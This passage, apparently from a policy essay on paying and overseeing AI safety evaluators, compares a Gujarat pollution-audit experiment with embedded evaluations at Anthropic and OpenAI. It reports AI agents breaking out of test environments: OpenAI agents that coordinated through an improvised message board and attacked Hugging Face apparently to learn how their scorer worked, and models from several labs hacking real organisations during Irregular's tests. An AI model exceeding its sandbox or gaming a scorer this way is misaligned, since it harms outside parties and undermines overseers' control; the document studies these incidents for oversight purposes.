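Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the old system, which let them compare those auditors' reports with independent measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself at 73% of plants, while the colleges found such readings at only 19%. The auditors seem to have invented readings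 that were low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

Some firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the difference was not simply due to better auditors choosing the new system. When they adjust for actual pollution, the estimated effect within firms remains fairly large but is no longer statistically significant.

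#### What happened to pollution

The researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with a standard error of 0.10. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

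The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, which the regulator treated most harshly. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of its actions against those that exceeded it by less than 50%. Truthful reports therefore appear to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report had serious consequences.

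The programme also seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### What the experiment can't separate

The Gujarat experiment, which supporters of flat pay often use as an example, tested flat pay together with random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and re-checks. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, so nobody can say how much each one contributed to the improvement.

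When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after allowing for earlier trends. This suggests that the bonus made reports more truthful. But every auditor under the new system became eligible at once, so another change at the same time could also explain the increase.

The higher fee probably did little by itself. It gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more per plant than the old system, but travel and proper measurements cost about 26,000 more for an auditor that had previously skipped them. A dishonest auditor would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings. Auditors more plausibly changed because they might be re-checked and lose later work as a result. The Gujarat evidence therefore supports separating auditors from the companies they audit and then checking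 their work, but it offers much weaker support for a flat fee without checks.

### How evaluating a model differs from measuring smoke

Gujarat's auditors had a short list of pollutants, standard instruments and a legal limit for each pollutant. Any competent team sampling the same chimney should have got a similar result. The main failure was that auditors didn't take the samples or lied about them, and a second visit could expose both.

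An evaluator of an AI model usually has to decide what to look for. Two honest teams can test the same model for the same number of days and find different flaws because one had a better idea. A re-check can show that an evaluator misreported its results. In one respect this is easier than with smoke, since a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and another team can repeat the same tests. It is much harder to show that an evaluator should have thought of a test it never ran. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would also need an agreed measurement to compare the findings with, and many dangerous abilities have no such measurement.

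Random assignment would also be harder. The regulator had dozens of certified audit firms to choose from, and more volunteered than the researchers needed, but few organisations can test whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons. Duflo and colleagues note that longer assignments may be better where auditors need a lot of time to learn about a client, and evaluators who have to understand a developer's internal systems probably would.

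The law also required Gujarat's plants to submit audits, and the regulator could cut off their electricity. Even so, roughly three in ten failed to submit a report each year. Developers who volunteer for evaluation can avoid an unwelcome evaluator more easily, by not inviting one.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | Who paid for the work |
|---|---|---|
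| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, with free computing credits from OpenAI |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Neither of these AI arrangements takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. They differ mainly in who pays.

#### METR at OpenAI

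In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI invited two staff members from the nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments.

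METR refused payment but still had a stake in what it reported. It acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of the investigators' decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. This suggests that access can influence an evaluator much as payment can, because even an evaluator that takes no money can lose its next investigation.

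#### Accenture at Anthropic

For now, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for in-house safety evaluations, but it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. It also acknowledges that the field has no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

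The arrangement seems to conflict with the Forum's condition about other business, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic had earlier announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture therefore has reason to want both Claude and its own relationship with Anthropic to do well, even if its evaluation fee is flat.

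There are some reasons to be less worried. Accenture is a large company with other clients and a reputation to protect. The deal is also not exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic will name more evaluators and Accenture will work for other developers. If a nonprofit such as METR examined the same systems with its own money, as Anthropic is discussing, readers could compare the two reports.

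#### Philanthropy and its critics

Nonprofits that refuse developers' money must raise funds elsewhere, often from philanthropists. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But The Straits Times reports that critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends this criticism to much of the AI Evaluator Forum. He traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies through charities to evaluators, and describes people moving between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspect those companies. He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the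 details would trust the assessment materially less.

These ties matter for public trust, but Bak-Coleman doesn't show that any evaluator softened a report because of them, and he says his point is about the structure, not anyone's intentions. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer a reassuring report, while a donor who fears an AI catastrophe might be more generous after an alarming one. Multi-year grants from donors with different views would weaken both pressures.

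#### Governments and pooled funds

Taxpayers fund government institutes such as UK AISI, so these institutes don't lose a client when they publish a harsh report. But a government may dislike a harsh report about a company whose AI investment it hopes to attract, and unless a law compels access, an institute needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

A pooled fund, modeled on the central fund in Gujarat, could collect a fixed contribution from every developer and pay evaluators from the total. But if developers still chose their evaluators, evaluators could still win work by being known for leniency. The researchers in Gujarat changed both how auditors were paid and how they were chosen.

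### What laws and agreements require

Several governments now expect developers to use outside auditors or evaluators, but their requirements deal more with having one than with who selects it. Illinois has gone furthest towards a firm duty. Charnock and colleagues report that its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit independently whether they comply with the relevant section of the law. That section requires developers, among other things, to publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The Illinois system resembles the old one in Gujarat in that the audited company hires the auditor.

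The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary, comes closer to requiring testing. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. This goes beyond checking paperwork, but the developer is again responsible for finding the evaluator.

At the White House in late September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers also signed a voluntary accord that commits their companies to using independent external auditors. According to Tom's Guide, the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate. A developer that disliked its auditor could presumably look for another.

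California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, but the registry doesn't by itself change who chooses or pays them. If enough qualified organisations joined, the state could use it to assign auditors at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

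## The case for making effort observable

Laws and agreements that require an outside auditor specify little about how much the auditor gets to see. Yet moral hazard arises because effort is hidden, so the most direct remedy is to let someone observe it. For AI developers, this mainly means embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Economists' decades-old results on the value of observing effort are encouraging, but they depend on conditions that AI evaluation only partly meets.

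### A supervisor who keeps the savings

*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) begins with two men lifting heavy cargo onto a truck. The total amount loaded doesn't show how much each man lifted. Alchian and Demsetz propose a specialist who watches the men work, estimates what each contributes and pays them accordingly. The specialist could slack too, so he keeps whatever is left after paying the others. He must also be able to dismiss a member or change one person's terms without renegotiating with the whole team. The budget breaker described earlier, by contrast, restores effort without watching anyone.

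An embedded evaluator can inspect a developer's systems, but it doesn't keep the savings from better safety work and can't dismiss an engineer who tests carelessly. The developer can usually decline to renew the evaluator's access. Alchian and Demsetz thought that watching works better for some jobs than for others. A supervisor can easily see whether a dockworker is lifting, but learns much less from watching a lawyer prepare a case. Most safety work, like the lawyer's, seems hard to judge by watching.

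### Which signals are worth having

Even imperfect observation of effort can be useful. In *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Holmström (1979) considers one worker who dislikes risk and whose effort is hidden. He shows that basing pay on an extra signal as well as the result improves the contract whenever the signal carries information about effort that the result doesn't already contain. This is now called the informativeness principle.

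Let *x* be the result, *y* the extra signal and *a* the worker's effort, and let f(x, y | a) be the probability of seeing that result and signal together. The best contract pays more when the ratio

f_a(x, y | a) / f(x, y | a)

is higher. The top line is the rate at which extra effort raises the probability, so the ratio is large for outcomes that point to hard work. If *y* doesn't affect the ratio once *x* is known, paying for *y* only adds luck to the worker's income.

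In the earlier example of a rare disaster, an evaluator needed $5 million at stake before it would spend $50,000 on a careful search. A signal of effort can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose access logs show that testers never opened most of the transcripts after 5% of careful searches and 50% of careless ones. Careful work then lowers the chance of a bad log by 45 percentage points, so a penalty of about $111,000 for a bad log is enough to make the careful search worthwhile. The length of the final report is useless as a signal if careless teams write reports as long as those of careful teams.

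Holmström's result requires a free signal that a court can verify, but an informative signal may not be worth the expense of collecting it. He also assumes only one kind of effort. An evaluator who loses money for leaving transcripts unopened will open them all, but may spend less time thinking about what they mean.

### Partners who act in turn

The team theorem assumes that partners can't react to each other's effort. Strausz (1999), in *Efficiency in Sequential Partnerships*, drops this assumption and shows that if partners act one after another, and each sees the earlier partners' effort before choosing their own, they can reach first-best effort while dividing exactly what they produce.

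The following rule for the running example shows why seeing earlier effort helps, though the rule is not Strausz's own. In the example, Y = 8d + 4e and first-best effort is d = 8 and e = 4.

| Joint result Y | Evaluator receives | Developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 30 | The rest |
| At least 64 but less than 80 | Nothing | Everything |
| Less than 64 | The first 40 | Anything above 40 |

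Suppose the developer goes first and chooses d = 8. This brings Y to 64, and the evaluator can't lower it. The evaluator earns 30 if it raises Y to 80, which costs it 8, and nothing if Y stays below 80. It therefore chooses e = 4 and keeps 22, while the developer keeps 18.

If the developer instead chooses d = 7.9, it produces only 63.2. The evaluator sees this, does nothing and takes 40. The developer receives 23.2 for effort that cost it 31.2. Every other shortfall also leaves the developer worse off than full effort, so it puts in full effort. If the two chose at the same time, the rule would fail, because a developer that cut its effort to 7.9 while the evaluator worked normally would bring Y to 79.2 and receive all of it.

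Having an evaluator start after the developer only partly meets the condition about order, because the developer acts again when it fixes the problems the evaluator found. The condition about seeing earlier effort is harder to meet, because most evaluators see a nearly finished model and some documents, and can only guess from these how hard the developer worked.

The rule above also needs a result that the parties can measure and write into a contract, and that luck barely affects. One point of bad luck would turn 80 into 79 and cost a diligent evaluator its whole payment. The rule also makes the evaluator 18 better off when the developer falls slightly short, which is an awkward incentive for someone whose job is to report on the developer. Strausz's result is therefore a reason to let evaluators see more, but it doesn't supply a contract they could sign today.

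### The first embedded assessments

Even a remote evaluation with generous access leaves most of a developer's work unseen. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through a remote connection. OpenAI provided a version without safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. Testing of this kind shows what the model does, but not whether anyone at the company responds when the company's monitoring raises an alarm.

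Evaluators have started to look at such internal systems. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities.

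The investigation of the Hugging Face attack took three people six days. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another during their test. METR found that about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. It also found that about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

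The investigators saw more because they were on the premises. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators asked how it had chosen them and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it supplied a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. An evaluator who received the first set by email might never have learned how incomplete it was.

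However, OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. The visit therefore revealed a lot about what the agents did but much less about how carefully OpenAI had worked before and after the attack. The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation into an incident and its causes could take weeks or months.

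Access to non-public information has also led evaluators to unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report using confidential material and concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support the claim.

These exercises are good evidence that outsiders with more access find more problems, but they offer little evidence on whether people work harder when somebody may look, which is the theory's most important prediction. Testing that would require comparing similar teams that did and did not expect a visit, which would be difficult with so few developers.

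### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-like access. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal.

On 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving this access to a team from METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers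 employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier and has similar publication rights.

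OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Each agreement's terms are much narrower. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, collected many of them.

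Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed, and the two have yet to agree on the scope of a broader assessment of monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and the two intend to work together for about eight more weeks in early 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, a company that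 studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

| Arrangement | People and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Three people, six days | Agents' behaviour in one incident |
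| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, results in October | Two people, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Covert misbehaviour and its detection |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks | Quality of alignment tests |

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It may well do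 so, and it started the program voluntarily. But none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is probably what a suspicious outsider would ask first.

### A scale for what an evaluator could verify

These arrangements are all called "embedded", but they differ greatly in how much a reader should trust the resulting reports. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor has checked more and taken less on trust.

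At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues set this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any company deception that would materially affect their conclusions. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

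In economic terms, the scale measures how much of the developer's effort an outsider could verify. At AAL-1 the auditor must largely accept a developer's claim to have repaired a weakness thoroughly. At AAL-2 the auditor might read the engineers' records and question them. The auditor could not rule out that someone had prepared those records to mislead until AAL-4.

Anthropic and METR appear to be aiming for something like AAL-2 in their agreement. OpenAI's agreements give deep access on particular questions, but not the view of the whole company that AAL-2 requires. Even the Hugging Face investigators had to take OpenAI's word that it had not redacted their transcripts, although they saw no sign that it had.

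### The observed party sets the terms

The developers have serious reasons for limiting what outsiders see and publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of the company's training and computing power. According to Reuters, both companies also worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to rivals.

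Evaluators can also be a weak point in security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues argue that having evaluators work on the developer's premises can reduce this risk, because the developer can physically control what leaves the building.

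Effort is hard to make observable because the same facts can be both valuable secrets and evidence of risk. For example, how a developer trained a model may explain why the model cheats. A redaction that protects a real trade secret looks the same to readers as one that hides careless work. Reuters reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, although their leaders had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic said the Reuters report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports.

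Some of these limits prevent outsiders from verifying effort that an evaluator can observe. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a test to meet a deadline, a regulator, an insurer or a court may never find out. Apollo can at least say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives readers a hint and OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

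The Hugging Face report shows a milder version of the problem. METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty of them in the public report, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Statements like this help readers judge how much to worry about the gaps. Brundage and colleagues suggest also giving the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

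In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluation team and chooses which employees the team may interview, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Still, an employee who wants to report a manager's careless work is unlikely to do so through the company.

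Access is voluntary, so a developer's willingness to grant it could be informative. A company that has done its safety work well has less to fear from visitors. But a refusal is only weak evidence of poor work, because secrecy is often a good excuse for refusing. If it never were, readers could treat every refusal as a sign of poor work, and developers would grant access to avoid that suspicion.

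Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that would make refusals more revealing. A developer would have to give evaluators whatever they asked for or tell them its specific reason for withholding it. Detailed reports would appear at least quarterly, and a named senior employee would have to answer for the company's response. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board. No law requires these terms, so a developer could still refuse to sign them. In a lawsuit, however, a court can order a company to hand over documents that it would never have shown an evaluator. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week the agreements came out, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

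### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators.

The two sides disagree about why the researchers were fired. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor how AI agents reason. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety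 organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, and said its work requires a high degree of trust. It also said it remains committed to bringing in outside evaluators and agrees with the researchers' recommendations on the subject.

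Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But whichever account is right, the dismissals could make embedded assessment less effective. Much of what an evaluator needs to know about effort isn't written down. An engineer knows whether a colleague read the transcripts or only skimmed them, and an evaluator can usually learn this only if the engineer is willing to talk. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious ones may avoid evaluators. Clear written rules about what staff may share would protect secrets and let employees know what they can safely tell evaluators.

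### What a small team can cover

A developer produces far more records than any visiting team can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

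The arithmetic supports him if the aim is to find everything. Suppose 13 of 1,300 transcripts contain a serious problem and a team has time to read 30 randomly chosen transcripts properly. The team has only a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the 13.

AI can read the rest, but not very reliably. The Hugging Face investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. METR says these agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time. In one case, an agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR didn't catch its analysis agents lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

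Small teams look better if the aim is to deter careless work. In the earlier inspection example, with a fine of 50, a 20% chance of a check was enough to make shirking on a repair unprofitable. A team that could examine just over a fifth of all repairs, chosen unpredictably, would therefore deter shirking on all of them. If the developer knows in advance which repairs the team will examine, it can neglect the rest without risking a fine.

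This makes a fixed, narrow scope more damaging than it may appear. If an agreement covers only one training run, the developer's staff know that nobody will look at the others. Charnock and colleagues list visits timed by the evaluator as one option for embedded assessments, and they recommend continuous access where possible. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this because it covers the company's risks, incidents and practices in general. The argument also depends on a real penalty for being caught, which for now is mostly embarrassment.

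### Who observes the evaluator

Giving outside evaluators access to a developer does not alone show how hard they work. A team with full access for a year can still read too little or follow only the easy leads.

In the running example, verifying the evaluator's effort would be more useful than verifying the developer's. If a court can verify *e* but not *d*, the contract can pay the evaluator 9 for choosing *e* = 4, which costs it 8, and let the developer keep the rest of *Y*. The developer then receives the full value of its own extra effort and chooses *d* = 8, so the net value reaches 40. Verifying only *d* would work equally well in theory, but the evaluator would then have to keep the remainder, and few nonprofits could bear that risk.

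Embedded assessment, by contrast, exposes the developer's effort. The public's stake in safety is a good reason to expose it anyway. A developer that captures only a quarter of the benefits of safety will stop at an effort of d = 2, however diligent the evaluator is. Regulators and customers can hardly demand more unless they know how much the developer is doing.

Some measures would make the evaluator's work more visible as well. METR published a long account of its methods and mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, which lets other researchers judge how much work it did. Reuters reports that the developers have discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams to prevent leaks. This would also show the developer how thoroughly the evaluators work, but staff would probably speak less freely with a colleague listening, and the public would learn nothing.

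Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation for poor work. Its inspectors would have the same trouble as the supervisor watching a lawyer, because they could count how many transcripts a team opened but would have to judge for themselves whether the team had looked for the right things.

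## Whether results show who did the work

Profit shares, bounties and penalties all tie money to a result, so they restore effort only if the result reflects effort. If it doesn't, flat pay and direct observation become more attractive, because neither depends on the result. For an AI model, the result could be a clean evaluation report (one that lists no serious problem), a period without a disaster, or a visible failure that people can investigate.

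### A clean report

Suppose 30% of the models that a developer submits have a serious flaw. A careful evaluator finds the flaw 80% of the time, and a careless one finds it 20% of the time. The careful evaluator then reports a flaw in 24% of all models and gives the other 76% a clean report, while the careless one reports a flaw in 6% and gives 94% a clean report. Someone who first thought the evaluator was equally likely to be careful or careless would, after seeing one clean report, raise the chance of carelessness only to 55%.

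Now suppose the developer works harder before the evaluation and cuts the share of flawed models to 5%. The two evaluators then write clean reports 96% and 99% of the time, so the developer's work has almost hidden the difference between them.

| Flawed models submitted | Evaluator | Clean reports | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Careful | 76% | 7.9% |
| 30% | Careless | 94% | 25.5% |
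| 5% | Careful | 96% | 1.0% |
| 5% | Careless | 99% | 4.0% |

When both parties work badly, 94% of reports are clean, compared with 96% when both work well. But a model that passes is about 25 times as likely to have a flaw when both work badly.

A longer record helps much less when flaws are rare. If 30% of models are flawed, ten clean reports in a row are about eight times as likely from a careless evaluator as from a careful one. If 5% are flawed, ten clean reports are only 1.4 times as likely from the careless evaluator, and it would take nearly 70 to reach the same eightfold difference. By then, many of the people who wrote the first reports might have left.

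Bounties are also riskier for evaluators when flaws are rare. If a careful search costs an extra $50,000, the bounty for a flaw must be about $280,000 to justify the careful search when 30% of models are flawed, and about $1.7 million when 5% are. A careful evaluator earns about $67,000 per evaluation on average in both cases, but in the second it gets paid only once in 25 evaluations.

A report that finds a flaw is better evidence of the evaluator's care, because a careful evaluator is four times as likely to produce one as a careless evaluator, however good the developer is. A flaw discovered after a clean report is evidence against both the evaluator and the developer. In this example, such a flaw is four times as likely if the evaluator was careless, and six times as likely if the developer submits flawed models 30% of the time instead of 5%.

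A third party can separate the two efforts by planting flaws. If it hides three flaws of the same difficulty in a copy of the model, a careful evaluator will find at least two of them 90% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time. The developer's work doesn't affect these figures. But somebody has already thought of the planted flaws, so they test an evaluator's diligence better than its ability to think of new ones.

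### A period without a disaster

Suppose careful safety work keeps the risk of a disaster at 1% a year for each system in use, and careless work raises it to 2%. If ten systems each run for ten years, the chance that none of them has a disaster is 37% with careful work and 13% with careless work. A perfect record therefore favours careful work by only about 2.8 to 1. Someone who started with even odds would need about 290 system-years without a disaster, or 29 years with ten systems, to be 95% confident that the work was careful.

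The two risks are much harder to tell apart when disasters are rarer. If the risks are 0.1% and 0.2%, 100 system-years without a disaster favour the safer hypothesis by only 1.1 to 1, and reaching 95% confidence takes about 2,900 such years.

Even a disaster might not settle the question. Exactly one disaster in 100 system-years would slightly favour the 1% hypothesis over the 2% one, by about 1.4 to 1, because a 2% risk would produce two disasters on average.

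These calculations are also optimistic. They treat each system-year as independent, but copies of one model share its flaws. A good record with older models is weaker evidence about a more capable one, and a quiet period may only mean that no competent attacker tried. Even if the risk did fall by half, the record wouldn't show whether the developer or the evaluator was responsible.

If a contract delayed payment until the results were informative, the money would come far too late to influence people's work. If a disaster occurred, the harm might exceed everything both parties own, and no payment could compensate people who had died. Milder failures happen more often and leave survivors, records and parties who can still pay, so they may be a better basis for rewards and penalties.

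### A visible failure: the tests run by Irregular

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests run by Irregular, an Israeli security company that assesses models' hacking skills before release. These incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company usually runs thousands of simulations before a release and has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. In one scenario, the model helped a malicious employee of a made-up company get into a database. Irregular's engineers had given the made-up company a name that matched a real internet domain. The instructions gave the address of the simulated target, but the machines could also reach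 the internet. In a handful of runs, the model attacked the real domain.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of the damage. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the last, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

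The other developers disclosed less. OpenAI (2026) said its model had exploited a website with the same name as the fictional target. Meta said its Muse Spark model had exploited a security vulnerability at another company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in two others.

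#### What the companies said about the cause

In Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, a Meta spokesperson blamed the evaluator, attributing the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that gave the model internet access. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. In NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called the company's statement "very brief and vague".

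Google implied much the same, though less directly. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said her team had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular told it about them and only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Google thought it didn't have to disclose them because the model had ultimately stopped.

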